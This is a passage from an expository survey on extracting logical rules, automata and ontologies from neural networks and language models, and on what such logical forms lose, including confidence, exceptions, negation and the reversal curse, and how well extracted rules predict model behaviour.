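Blum and colleagues show that the learner can instead keep the quasi-Horn rules and reproduce the network's entire behaviour, provided the equivalence queries check for this. But each of these rules covers only a single case. With 26 properties, 16.8 million combinations lack both *a* and *b*, and the learner would need a separate rule to exclude each one.

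Let *k* be the number of cases that the network rejects but the envelope allows, *m* the number of rules in the envelope, and *n* the number of properties. From the proof of their Theorem 10, the algorithm needs at most

(2*n* + 1)(*m* + *k*) equivalence queries and (*n* + 1)(*m* + *k*)² membership queries.

(As printed, the theorem multiplies *m*² by *k*² in the second bound, which can't be right because it would give zero membership queries whenever *k* is zero.) For 26 properties and ten rules, a network that behaves exactly like a Horn program needs at most 530 equivalence queries and 2,700 membership queries. With 1,000 exceptions, the limits rise to about 53,500 and 27.5 million. The method is therefore practical only for networks whose behaviour is close to a set of Horn clauses.

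A better algorithm probably can't remove this limitation. Blum and colleagues prove that learning Horn envelopes quickly is at least as hard as quickly learning any formula built from "and", "or" and "not", which researchers have long considered infeasible in general. For every property *a*, their proof adds a second property, `not_a`, that holds exactly when *a* doesn't. The rule "a or b" then becomes a prohibition, `false :- not_a, not_b`, which the envelope preserves. The same translation works for any other rule, so an algorithm that learned envelopes quickly could also learn any such formula quickly.

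An inspector who suspects that a network follows a rule about alternatives can add the negated properties to the vocabulary to make that rule visible, but this makes the search harder.

### Pronouns and occupations

Blum and colleagues tried the approach on the base and large versions of BERT and of RoBERTa, a variant of BERT with more training. All four networks were already old in 2023. They wanted to see whether the networks link occupations more closely to gender than to place or period of birth. They started with 60 occupations that earlier research had found to be the most gender-biased in BERT, measured the bias with ordinary prompts, and kept ten with a clear bias.

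The learner stopped after 50, 100 or 200 equivalence queries, with ten runs at each setting. With 200 queries, these five rules appeared in every run on all four networks:

```
false :- nurse, male.
false :- priest, female.
false :- footballer, female.
false :- banker, female.
false :- mathematician, female.
```

The first rule records that, in this template, the network gave "She" a higher probability than "He" whenever the occupation was nurse, although it reads like a claim that no man is a nurse. One of the test entries from Wikidata was a male nurse born in Germany in 1905. For the corresponding sentence, the network gave "She" 79% and "He" 7%. A split of 51% to 49% would have led to the same rule, because the query records only which pronoun was more probable.

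Some rules involve exceptions. In all ten runs, BERT-large yielded `australia :- lawyer, female`. This rule, which literally reads "all female lawyers come from Australia", means that BERT-large preferred "She" for a lawyer only when the sentence placed her in Australia. Similarly, RoBERTa-large preferred "She" for a diplomat only when the sentence placed her in Oceania, a separate entry from Australia in the list of places. The method's main advantage over testing one suspicion at a time is that it finds combinations like these, which few people would think to ask about.

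The smaller networks reliably excluded women from all six occupations that they linked to men, but with 100 queries they excluded men only from nursing. Blum and colleagues conclude that the bias is stronger against women. Alternatively, BERT may just be more likely to predict "He" in short biographies, whatever the occupation. With 200 queries, the smaller networks also began to produce rules against male dancers, but only for particular continents.

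Stopping at a fixed number of queries also leaves some rules stronger than the network's behaviour justifies, because the learner starts from the strongest possible rule and weakens it. With 100 queries, seven of the ten runs on RoBERTa-large included a rule that male singers were all born before 1875. With 200, fewer than seven runs included this rule, and most had a weaker one that no male singers were born between 1951 and 1970. Additional counterexamples had probably refuted the first rule.

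Better rules took much longer:

| Equivalence queries | Hours per run, base networks | Hours per run, large networks |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 3.1–3.2 | 5.1 |
| 200 | 12–13 | 15–16 |

But the template can produce only 660 sentences. Running them all through BERT would have been easy and would have shown the network's complete behaviour for this template, with no sampling error. Exact learning becomes worthwhile only when there are too many cases to run them all. For example, ten more attributes with ten values each would raise the number of sentences to 6.6 trillion.

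### What the template decides in advance

The researchers' choices determined much of the result in advance. The rules can mention only the 26 properties in the table, so the method couldn't have discovered a link between gender and salary, for example. The network's answers were only ever pronouns. All ten occupations had a known bias, so the experiment couldn't show how common such bias is among occupations in general. As Blum and colleagues say, the stereotypes they extracted all match what ordinary prompting had already found. This agreement supports the method but adds little to what was known about BERT.

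Inferring "nurses are women" from `false :- nurse, male` requires the assumption that everyone is either male or female. The rule for this assumption, "male or female", has the same form as "a or b", the kind of rule that an envelope can lose, so Blum and colleagues had to add it themselves when interpreting the results.

Like TREPAN's trees, these rules are fitted to the network's answers, so there is more reason to think they match its behaviour than there is for prompted Horn clauses. But they are fitted only to sentences made from the template. Blum and colleagues cite research in which changing a template's grammatical tense changed the apparent link between gender and occupation. An inspector would have to test the rules on job advertisements before using them to predict what BERT does there.

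A later paper, *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues, 2024), extracted decision trees from BERT-based networks with an explicit guarantee of this kind of fidelity. Under certain conditions, each tree is "probably approximately correct" (PAC), meaning that with high probability it disagrees with the network on only a small share of inputs. The trees again showed occupational gender bias.

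### Automata from recurrent networks

Another of Angluin's algorithms, L*, learns *finite automata* instead of Horn clauses. A finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time and moves between a fixed number of states. It can be written as a definite clause grammar with one rule for each move. This one accepts strings with an even number of *a*'s:

```
even --> [].
even --> [b], even.
even --> [a], odd.
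odd  --> [b], odd.
odd  --> [a], even.
```

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav used L* on recurrent networks in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2018). Like an automaton, a recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and updates an internal state, so an automaton is a natural way to describe it. For a membership query, they gave the network a string and recorded whether the network accepted it. For equivalence queries, they divided the network's possible internal states into a small number of regions instead of relying on random strings. This gave them a second, rougher automaton to compare with the learner's. When the two automata classified a string differently, they ran the network on it. Either the learner's automaton was wrong, which gave a counterexample, or the regions were too coarse and had to be split.

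This search can find errors that ordinary testing misses. Some of the networks, including one that recognised email addresses, had scored perfectly on their test data, but the extraction still found strings that they misclassified. Random testing would rarely find such strings. The method requires access to the network's internal states as well as its answers. It also doesn't carry over directly to today's chatbots, which mostly use transformers, because a transformer has access to the whole text at each step instead of compressing it into one state of fixed size.

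### Ontologies learned by asking about categories

In computer science, an *ontology* is a formal description of the categories in a field and how they relate. Biology and medicine use many of them. Ozaki and colleagues have applied exact learning to ontologies written in a language called EL, which can express statements such as "algae are plants" and "a carnivore is an animal that eats some meat". The first statement is an ordinary Horn clause, `plant(X) :- algae(X)`.

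A membership query in this setting is a question about a general statement, such as "Can Algae be considered a subcategory of Plant?", whereas the pronoun experiment presented one person at a time. The learner still selects the statements and works out how they fit together. But each yes from the model gives a general statement, so this method is closer to asking for the rules outright.

The simplest method is to ask the model about every pair of categories. Magnini, Ozaki and Squarcialupi tried this with five models in a short 2024 paper, *Actively Learning Ontologies from LLMs*. Their results show why an extractor must also ask about false statements. The smaller of two Llama 2 models correctly answered "true" to 64 of 67 statements taken from five ontologies. But when the researchers asked about every pair of categories in the football ontology, it seems to have answered "true" every time,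 and was right on only 21%. GPT-3.5 was right on 68%.

Magnini, Squarcialupi and colleagues ran a fuller study, *Actively Learning EL Terminologies from Large Language Models* (2025). They gave a learning program the vocabulary of an existing ontology and had it reconstruct the connections between the terms by questioning one of four open models. Because some models tended to answer "true" to any long question, they changed the program to leave out redundant terms and split long questions into short ones. With one of the prompts, these changes raised the combined score for the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model from about 0.5 to about 0.7, where 1 is perfect.

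The wording of the instructions had a large effect. These are the results for Mixtral, the largest of the four models, with questions in ordinary English:

| Ontology | Instructions | Share of true statements found | Share of learned statements that were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | answer only true or false | 89% | 69% |
| Animals | with added guidelines | 23% | 100% |
| Cell types | answer only true or false | 97% | 32% |
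| Cell types | with added guidelines | none | – |

One guideline was to answer "False" when unsure, and another was that statements with many terms are probably false. Adding the guidelines changed the learned ontology of cell types from nearly complete, though full of errors, to empty, much like the butterfly effects Tarau warned of. The guidelines change how confident the model must be to answer "True", and a program built from yes-or-no answers does not show that threshold. Recording the probability of "True" for each statement would preserve more information.

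"True" in the table means that the statement follows from the original ontology, so a statement can be correct about the world and still count as an error. For example, Mistral's answers implied that carnivores eat some animals, which is correct but wasn't in the ontology. The rule that carnivores are mammals, also from Mistral, was a real mistake.

Magnini and colleagues also ran the learning program with a perfect oracle, software loaded with the original ontology, to find out how many of the errors came from the program itself. It then learned no false statements and found between 79% and 100% of the true ones, so most of the errors came from the language models' answers. The results were weaker for medicine. With Mistral answering, the program found between 16% and 48% of the true statements in nine sets of terms from GALEN, a large medical ontology. All four models date from 2023 and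 2024, and current models may well do better.

The small share that the learner missed even with a perfect oracle is due to loose sampling. For each check of its hypothesis, the program used a sample of this size:

ln(*A<sup>n</sup>*/*δ*) / *ε*

Here *A* is the number of possible statements, *n* is the number of statements in the original ontology, *ε* is the tolerated error and *δ* is the tolerated chance of exceeding it. Magnini and colleagues set *ε* at 20% and *δ* at 10%. The animal ontology has 12 statements out of 6,936 possible ones, which gives a sample of 542. Reducing the error to 1% would take about 10,800 random questions, more than asking about all 6,936 statements. The guarantee also assumes that the oracle's answers fit some ontology of the permitted kind, but a language model's answers may not. If a model labels two statements as true but a third that follows from them as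 false, the program still records the third as true.

In *attribute exploration*, a method older than language models, software proposes a general rule and a human expert either confirms it or gives a real counterexample. Borchmann and colleagues point out that this suits people better than Angluin's equivalence queries, which can require the oracle to describe something that doesn't exist. Attribute exploration also yields the Horn envelope even when the field doesn't follow Horn clauses, though it may take a huge number of questions. *Verifiable Knowledge Expansion through Retrieval-Grounded Formal Concept Analysis* (2026) applies the technique to rare coordination disorders and their symptoms. According to that paper, the classical method can produce a complete set of rules if the vocabulary is fixed and the expert is reliable.

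Language models don't yet meet the second condition. *Large Language Models as Oracles for Ontology Alignment* (2025) reports on using them to match terms between two ontologies. An existing program, LogMap, did most of the matching, and a language model checked only the uncertain matches. This improved LogMap's results, but the paper describes the language models as "far from a perfect Oracle".

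Other recent research does not rely on the model's memory. *APOLO* (Mai, Kochnev and colleagues, 2026) automatically improves the prompts a language model uses to build an ontology from a text.

The fixed vocabulary is the bigger restriction for inspecting parametric memory, because a learner can only connect the terms it is given. An inspector could take class names from a crawl and use a learner to find out how the model relates them, which would combine the crawl's coverage with the learner's more systematic questioning.

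## What does the logical form lose or add?

Every extractor writes the model's answers as facts and rules, which seldom mean exactly what the answers meant. The translation loses some information, such as how sure the model was, and the resulting program can yield conclusions that the model never gave. Both changes lower behavioural fidelity, because an inspector who reads the clauses will expect the model to act accordingly.

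### Confidence

Suppose an inspector asks a model ten times where a minor composer was born, and it answers Florence six times and Rome four times. When the inspector asks for the capital of France, it answers Paris every time. A program that keeps the most frequent answers contains:

```
born_in(composer, florence).
capital(france, paris).
```

The two lines look equally certain, although the first is close to a guess.

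Keeping only the claims that pass a high probability threshold can still produce a program that is certain to contain an error. The *lottery paradox*, which Gheorghiu discusses in connection with disjunction, is an example. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing, so the statement "this ticket will lose" passes a 99% threshold for every ticket. Together, the 1,000 statements imply that no ticket wins, which is false.

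### Exceptions

"Birds fly" is a *generic*, a general statement about a kind that allows exceptions. The penguins, ostriches and emus mentioned in *Know your exceptions* (2024) don't make it false. A Horn clause, however, applies to everything that meets its conditions:

```
flies(X) :- bird(X).
bird(X) :- penguin(X).
penguin(pingu).
```

The minimal model contains `flies(pingu)`, although a language model that supplied all three lines would probably deny that penguins fly.

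Reading the rule as "most birds fly" would suit this example but not generics as a whole. People accept "Lions have manes" and reject "Lions are male", even though more lions are male than have manes. Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, tested whether language models follow a formula that earlier researchers had fitted to people's ratings:

*A* = −1.81 + 0.04*P* + 1.16*C* − 0.01*PC*

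*A* is how acceptable the statement is, from −3 to +3. *P* is how common the property is within the kind, from 0 to 100. *C* is how strongly the property points to that kind rather than to others, from −3 to +3. If we guess *P* = 40 and *C* = 2.5 for having a mane, *A* is 1.7, so the statement is acceptable. If we guess *P* = 50 and *C* = −2 for being male, *A* is −1.1.

The two factors influenced the responses of twelve models much as they influence people's, though less clearly, and the factual truth of the statement had the most influence. The clause `has_mane(X) :- lion(X)` records none of these influences and implies that every lioness has a mane.

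But some models may themselves treat generics as universal rules, in which case the clause is a fair record of their behaviour. Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave 28 models pairs of premises such as "Cats are cute" and "Chuck is a cat". Asked whether one could reasonably infer that Chuck is cute, the models correctly answered yes 80% of the time on average. Asked whether this follows deductively, they correctly answered no only 25% of the time. Reading "cats" as "all cats" would produce this pattern, but so would a habit of answering yes. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

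### Negation and missing facts

A Horn program can forbid a claim, as in `false :- capital(portugal, madrid)`, but it can't derive that the claim is false and use that result in other rules. Getting negative claims out of a model is also unreliable. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) inserted a negation into questions that models had answered correctly, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" Eight models repeated their original answer, here "Madrid", in 37% to 71% of cases. The rate was 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and about 40% for Claude Sonnet 5. Models repeated the original answer more often when they were more confident of it.

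These questions are odd, and a model might treat the "not" as a typo. Still, an extractor that used them to collect negative facts would fill the program with false ones. Asking "Is Madrid the capital of Portugal?" and recording a "no" seems safer.

Prolog treats any claim it can't derive as false, which is called *negation as failure*. This relies on the *closed-world assumption* that everything true is in the program or follows from it. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) shows how this assumption can fail, using a small knowledge base about Marie Curie. It lists her Nobel Prize in Physics but not the one in Chemistry, so the assumption wrongly implies that she never won the Chemistry prize.

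The *open-world assumption* treats a missing fact as unknown. This avoids the mistake about the Chemistry prize, but the program can never answer "no", even when asked whether Curie was Australian. *A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs* (2015) mentions a compromise, the local closed-world assumption, which treats a list as complete if the knowledge base has at least one entry for that subject and relation. The knowledge base already lists two awards for Curie, so the compromise would also wrongly rule out the Chemistry prize.

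Some lists can't be completed. Razniewski and colleagues point out that Einstein played the violin as a hobby, but that it's unclear whether going for walks or eating chocolate should count. For a relation like `hobbies`, we can therefore learn very little about Einstein or the model from a missing triple.

(Horn clauses also can't express "a or b", which is why the envelopes in the previous section could lose such rules.)

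### Context, time and shifting words

"Water boils at 100 °C" is a good answer to a question about cooking at sea level. The triple (water, boiling point, 100 °C) omits the altitude, so it is wrong for La Paz, where water boils at about 88 °C.

The context also includes the wording of the prompt. *Are LLMs classical or nonmonotonic reasoners?* (2024) reports that models were less likely to agree with generics like "Birds fly" after reading an exception such as "Penguins do not fly". Agreement also fell when the prompt mentioned an example that fitted the rule, or even a random one. The same model could therefore produce `flies(X) :- bird(X)` in one conversation but not in another.

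Because triples have no slot for dates, a crawler that queries the model about Angela Merkel and Olaf Scholz may collect both `chancellor(merkel, germany)` and `chancellor(scholz, germany)`. These facts contradict each other under a rule that a country has only one chancellor, and the inspector may blame the model.

A word can also change its meaning from one prompt to the next. In answer to a question about statistics, a model might say that a drug has a significant effect, meaning that chance is an unlikely explanation. In answer to a question about treatment, it might say that doctors should consider drugs with a significant effect, meaning a large one. Put together, the answers become:

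```
significant(drug_a).
worth_considering(X) :- significant(X).
```

The program now recommends a drug whose effect may be tiny. The ID numbers in GPTKB 2.0 can separate two things called Munich, but they don't separate two senses of an adjective.

### Four meanings of "if"

The sign `:-` has one meaning in logic, but extractors use it for several kinds of connection:

| Connection | Original statement | Clause | Problem |
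|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | A bachelor is an unmarried man | `bachelor(X) :- unmarried(X), man(X).` | Bachelors needn't be unmarried, because the clause runs only one way |
| Cause | Smoking causes lung cancer | `lung_cancer(X) :- smokes(X).` | Every smoker has lung cancer |
| Part | A bicycle has wheels, a frame and pedals | `bicycle :- wheels, frame, pedals.` | A heap of parts is a bicycle |
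| Association | Symbolic reasoning is a topic in logic programming | `'Logic Programming' :- 'Symbolic reasoning'.` | The clause has no clear meaning |

The last clause comes from Tarau's run on logic programming, and the house-fire example showed how his prompts for causes can go wrong.

Even a causal rule without exceptions would lose the direction of causation when written in logical form. "If there is smoke, there is fire" and "if there is fire, there is smoke" can both help someone work out what has happened, but only fire causes smoke. Someone who took the first rule, `fire :- smoke`, to mean that smoke causes fire would try to prevent fires by removing smoke, which would not work.

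### Skills

A model's ability to write a limerick about any town isn't a list of claims. The extractor could obtain the rule that a limerick has five lines and rhymes AABBA. A program could use that rule to check a finished poem, but the rule is little help in finding a good last line. Translating a joke or noticing that a letter sounds angry presents the same difficulty. Razniewski and colleagues limit their survey to knowledge that fits a structured format, and leave out knowledge of things like motion, scent and rhythm. A program extracted from a model has the same limit, so an inspector could read every line of it and learn almost nothing about how well the model writes.

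### Conclusions the model never stated

The most important addition is deduction. Suppose a model gives two acceptable answers, that a violinist's hand is part of the violinist and that the violinist is part of an orchestra. An inspector adds the rule that a part of a part is a part of the whole:

```
part_of(hand, violinist).
part_of(violinist, orchestra).
part_of(X, Z) :- part_of(X, Y), part_of(Y, Z).
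```

It follows that the hand is part of the orchestra. The model never output this statement and would probably label it false, because "part of" means a piece of a body in the first answer and a member of a group in the second.

Ordinary errors also compound when a conclusion depends on several triples. About 75% of the triples in the GPT-4.1 crawl were true. If errors are independent, the chance that two triples are both true is 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%, and the chance that four are all true is about 32%.

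Errors are not really independent, but the possible range is easy to work out. The probability is highest if the errors always occur together and lowest if they overlap as little as possible:

| Premises | Lowest possible | Independent errors | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 50% | 56% | 75% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 75% |
| 4 | 0% | 32% | 75% |

Errors probably cluster. If the model invents a person, most of the triples about that person will be wrong, and a model that is poorly informed about a subject is likely to make several mistakes about it. For a given number of errors, clustering leaves more pairs of triples in which both are right. The result for two premises would then lie between 56% and 75%.

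The table gives the chance that all the premises are true, which isn't quite the chance that the conclusion is true, because a conclusion can be true even when a premise is false. Wrong objects in the GPT-4.1 crawl were usually related to the right answer, so a triple might give Kraków as someone's birthplace instead of Warsaw. The program would still correctly conclude that the person was born in Poland.

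True premises can also lead to a false conclusion. The film *Munich* is a notable work of the actor Mathieu Amalric, and the city of Munich is in Germany. If the film and the city share an entry, the program can derive that one of Amalric's notable works is a place in Germany. Chains of triples are especially prone to this error because they link any triples with matching names.

An inspector searching for something unusual should expect a much higher share of errors than the knowledge base's overall accuracy suggests. Suppose 10 of the 100,000 people in a knowledge base really held office in two countries at once, and errors make it look as if another 90 did. A search for such people returns 100 names, and 90 of them are wrong, even though this error affects fewer than one entry in a thousand.

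### Triples work from both ends

A program can use the triple (Tom Cruise, mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer) to answer both who Cruise's mother is and whose mother Pfeiffer is, but a language model may be able to answer only the first question. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it named the parent 79% of the time. They then asked it for the celebrity child of each parent in the resulting 1,573 pairs. GPT-4 named the child for only 33% of them, even with ten attempts at each question.

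Celebrities' parents are mostly obscure, so part of the gap could come from how rarely text mentions them first. To control what the model had seen, Berglund and colleagues also trained GPT-3 further on invented facts, such as "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne", with 30 wordings of each. Given the description, GPT-3 produced the right name 96.7% of the time, but given the name, it produced the right description only 0.1% of the time. When the training facts put the name first, asking for the name from the description made the correct name no more probable than a random one.

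The failure arises because training on "A is B" makes the network better at predicting B after A, but not necessarily at predicting A after B. GPT-4 easily reverses a statement that is in the prompt, so the difficulty isn't with the logic itself. An extractor should therefore test the reverse direction in a fresh conversation. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) also traces the problem to word order and reports that training on both orders largely removed it.

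Training on more text doesn't guarantee that a model learns facts in both orders. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, note that a few facts are very common in text and most are rare, so the problem persists even with trillions of words of training data. They improved results by also training on reversed text, keeping names intact. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, raised a small model's success on reversal tasks from near zero to 50% by changing its training data. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that models that fill in blanks using the words on both sides also fail at reversals.

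The gap is smaller in recent large models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on facts from Wikipedia that each model could complete when given the original passage. Without reasoning first, GPT-5 answered 82.9% of questions in the original direction and 74% in reverse. With reasoning, the nine-point gap shrank to two. In multiple-choice questions, the reverse direction was no harder for any of the 13 models. Whether a reversed triple matches a model's behaviour therefore depends on whether the model has to produce the name or only recognise it.

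A triple stores a fact as a single item, but a model that answers in both directions may store it as two. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared training methods that reduce the reversal curse. When they changed the training so that the model never had to predict the first name in a fact, reverse accuracy fell to 0% on all three datasets. Inside the trained networks, the activity for a fact and for its reverse was far apart, as if the network had stored two separate entries. The networks were small and the facts artificial, and the tests could have missed a more complicated connection between the entries. But if large models work this way, correcting the fact in one direction could leave the other unchanged, and the triple would not show this.

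### Richer logics and their costs

Some of these losses can be reduced by writing the program in a more expressive language. *Weighted clauses* attach a probability to a rule or fact. In ProbLog, a probabilistic version of Prolog, the bird rule could be:

```
0.9::flies(X) :- bird(X).
```

This gives each bird a 90% chance of flying, and ProbLog calculates the probability of any conclusion that follows. Given two facts with probability 0.75, it would calculate the 56% above.

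The ratings and similarity scores in Tarau's system could serve as weights, but they measure relevance and closeness more than truth. ProbLog also treats separately weighted facts as independent. If one chain of two triples gave a conclusion a probability of 56%, two such chains with no triples in common would give it 81%. But if both chains repeated the same mistake in different words, the second would add no support, and the probability should stay at 56%. Calculating exact probabilities can also become very slow for large programs.

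*Answer-set programming* is better suited to exceptions, because its rules can include conditions that something has *not* been shown:

```
flies(X) :- bird(X), not abnormal(X).
abnormal(X) :- penguin(X).
```

An answer-set program can conclude that a bird flies unless it can show that the bird is abnormal, as penguins are. *LOGicalThought* (2025) gets a similar result by having a language model label the rules and declare that the penguin rule overrides the bird rule. Answer-set programs can also represent that something is definitely false, and they allow "a or b" as a conclusion. Tarau suggests using them to reason with the phrases that his oracle rejects.

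The drawback is that someone has to list the exceptions, and the list is never finished. Besides penguins, it has to include ostriches, chicks and birds with broken wings. If the crawl missed the fact that Pingu is a penguin, the program will treat it as false and again derive that he flies, so the closed-world problem now affects the exceptions. Rules can also conflict without an exception to determine which one applies. In a standard example that Kirkpatrick and Sterken use, Quakers are pacifists, Republicans are not, and Nixon was both. Depending on how the rules are written, an answer-set program may produce two alternative sets of conclusions or none, and the inspector has to decide how to interpret the result. Finding the sets can also take far longer than computing a Horn program's minimal model.

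To handle missing facts, Razniewski and colleagues describe *completeness statements*, which mark particular lists as complete. If a source gives the number of Nobel laureates in physics as 218 and the knowledge base lists all 218, it's safe to conclude that nobody else has won. Razniewski and colleagues measure completeness by *recall*, the share of all true statements of a given kind that the knowledge base contains. An inspector instead needs the share of the *model's* statements that it contains, and no encyclopedia can supply the total number of statements the model would make. A list of physics laureates may include every real winner and still omit someone the model would wrongly name as one.

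*Provenance* means storing where each clause came from, including the prompt, the full answer, the model's version and any changes the software made. An inspector can then see that "significant" came from a question about statistics, or that the model named Cruise's mother but nobody asked it about Pfeiffer's son. The inspector can also see when two premises came from the same reply, which is a reason not to treat their errors as independent. The records take up storage, and somebody still has to read them to find and correct errors.

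Adding dates to the facts removes the false conflict over Germany's chancellor:

```
chancellor(merkel, germany, 2005, 2021).
chancellor(scholz, germany, 2021, 2025).
```

Every rule that uses dated facts must compare their periods, which makes the rule longer and easier to get wrong. The model also has to supply more information. If it got the name, the first year and the last year right 90% of the time each, with independent errors, only 73% of the dated facts would be entirely correct.

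## Do the stated rules agree with each other and with what the model does?

An inspector can check an elicited program without any outside source by comparing its clauses with each other, which is how Ghosh and colleagues found the one-way marriages in GPTKB. The inspector can also compare the program with the model's answers to new questions. A program whose rules don't contradict each other can still predict those answers badly.

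### Repairing contradictory answers

Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021), in *BeliefBank*, repaired a model's answers with a *constraint solver*, a program that removes contradictions while changing as little as possible. They asked Macaw, a question-answering model, whether statements about 85 animals and plants were true, such as "a poodle is a dog". Macaw answered yes or no to each, with a confidence score. It accepted about 98% of the true statements, but it also accepted many false ones, such as "a poodle is a bathroom", so only about 54% of the statements it accepted were true.

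The researchers took 2,612 constraints from existing databases of common knowledge, for example that dogs have tails and that nothing is both a bird and a fish. The solver assigns a penalty for reversing each answer, based on Macaw's confidence, and a penalty for breaking each constraint. It then looks for the combination of true and false answers with the lowest total penalty, a problem known as *weighted MaxSAT*.

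In one case, Macaw had accepted that a pine is a plant, a tree and a vertebrate. Suppose its confidence was 0.9 for plant, 0.9 for tree and 0.6 for vertebrate. Suppose also that it costs 1.0 to break "no plant is a vertebrate" and 0.8 to break "every tree is a plant". (These prices are invented.) The solver's options are:

| Answers reversed | Total cost |
|---|---|
| none | 1.0 |
| vertebrate | 0.6 |
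| plant | 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7 |
| plant and tree | 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 |

The cheapest option is to reverse "a pine is a vertebrate", which is also the correct one.

Kassner and colleagues measured consistency by how often the system accepted a constraint's conclusion when it had accepted the condition. The solver raised consistency from 72.5% to 96.0%. It also raised the F1 score, which combines the share of true statements found with the share of accepted statements that are true, from 69.3 to 85.8. Adding relevant earlier answers to each prompt brought consistency to 97.0% and F1 to 86.6. For example, Macaw normally answered that swallows have gills, but it answered correctly when the prompt included its earlier answer that a swallow is not a fish.

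The gain in accuracy comes partly from how the test was made. The researchers labelled some facts by hand and derived the rest from the same constraints that the solver enforced, so an answer that broke a constraint was likely to count as wrong. The solver also introduced errors. Macaw had correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but it had also answered that rats have tails and catch mice. Several weak constraints linked such properties to cats, and together they outweighed the correct answer, so the solver changed it to say that a rat is a cat.

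People supplied the constraints in *BeliefBank*, but in *Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) the model supplies the constraints as well as the beliefs. The system, REFLEX, prompts the model for reasons that would support each possible answer to a multiple-choice question, then for reasons behind those reasons, much as DeepLLM does. Unlike DeepLLM, it also queries the model on whether each reason is true and whether the reasons imply the conclusion. It then adds the negation of every statement. The resulting network averages more than 350 nodes per question, and the solver then repairs it.

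One question was about what happens when you heat ice. The model accepted that heating ice melts it and that melting ice leaves a puddle. It also accepted that these two statements imply that heating ice will leave a puddle, but it rejected the conclusion itself. The solver reversed that rejection, which gave the right answer.

| Question set | Consistency before | Consistency after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
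|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 87.0% | 96.1% | 79.4% | 79.9% |
| OBQA | 88.2% | 95.9% | 74.0% | 75.0% |
| QuaRTz | 85.7% | 96.6% | 80.2% | 80.0% |

Consistency rose by 8 to 11 points, while accuracy barely changed. This suggests that much of the accuracy gain in *BeliefBank* came from the constraints people supplied. The model's own rules could be badly wrong. For example, from the premises that some people don't mind not moving for an hour and that breathing is a kind of movement, the model derived that some people don't mind not breathing for an hour.

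After the repair, the program describes the language model and the solver together. Kassner and colleagues say that REFLEX's explanations are faithful to the overall system, but not necessarily to how the language model itself reasons. Neither project changed the language model's weights, so the model will presumably still deny that heating ice leaves a puddle if asked again in a new conversation. Every reversal replaces an answer the model gave with one it didn't give, so repair can only lower the program's agreement with the answers it was built from.

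A repaired program might still predict some other answers better than the original, since Macaw's answer about gills changed when the prompt included a reminder about fish. But an inspector who wants to know what the model believes should keep the original program and the list of reversals. That list shows where the model's answers conflict, which may be more useful than knowing how a solver would settle the conflicts.

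### How to test a rule on new cases

To measure behavioural fidelity, an inspector can proceed as follows:

1. Elicit a rule in one conversation and save it. Nobody may edit it afterwards.
2. Choose new cases for which the rule gives a definite answer.
3. Have a computer or a person work out what the rule predicts, without seeing the model's answers.
4. Put the cases to the model in fresh conversations, with no mention of the rule.
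5. Count the matches, and compare the count with how well someone could predict the answers without the rule.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) tests whether a model's explanations help a predictor guess what the model will do. The predictor sees the model's answer to one question and guesses its answer to a related one, first without the model's explanation and then with it. Only the improvement between the two guesses counts in the explanation's favour. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes a similar test with human and machine predictors, and points out that an explanation can also mislead the predictor and make its guesses worse.

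The new cases must also include some where the rule and its plausible alternatives give different results. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) describes 79 language models that learned to turn English statements into questions. Two rules turn "The dog has eaten" into "Has the dog eaten?" One moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and the other moves the auxiliary of the main clause. All 79 models did perfectly on sentences like those in their training data, where the two rules give the same result. On sentences where the rules give different results, the models split into two groups. Given "The dog that is barking has eaten", a model that follows the first rule would produce "Is the dog that barking has eaten?"

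### Models that state a rule and then misapply it

In 2023, models could often write down a good rule without being able to follow it. Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, showed GPT-4 examples of inputs and outputs and asked for the rule that connects them. In the MiniSCAN tasks, GPT-4 saw 14 commands with their translations and wrote a small grammar to translate new ones. A parser applied the grammar, and GPT-4 could revise the grammar if it mistranslated any of the 14 examples. In the two best settings, the finished grammar translated every new command correctly in 85% and 95% of the tasks. When GPT-4 had to apply the grammars itself, the share of tasks with no errors fell from more than 80% to almost zero.

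This measure is strict, because one mistake means the whole task counts as failed. If a task had ten test commands and GPT-4 had an independent 80% chance of getting each one right, it would get all ten right 11% of the time. A low score therefore doesn't mean that GPT-4 got every translation wrong. But in most tasks, an inspector who used the grammar to predict GPT-4's translations would have got at least one wrong, even though the grammar described the task accurately.

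Models also didn't reliably accept rules that they should have known. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Reason with Rules?*, collected 14,647 rules in Prolog form. This is one of them, slightly reformatted:

```
can_not_eat(X, Y) :- allergic_to(X, Z), contains(Y, Z).
```

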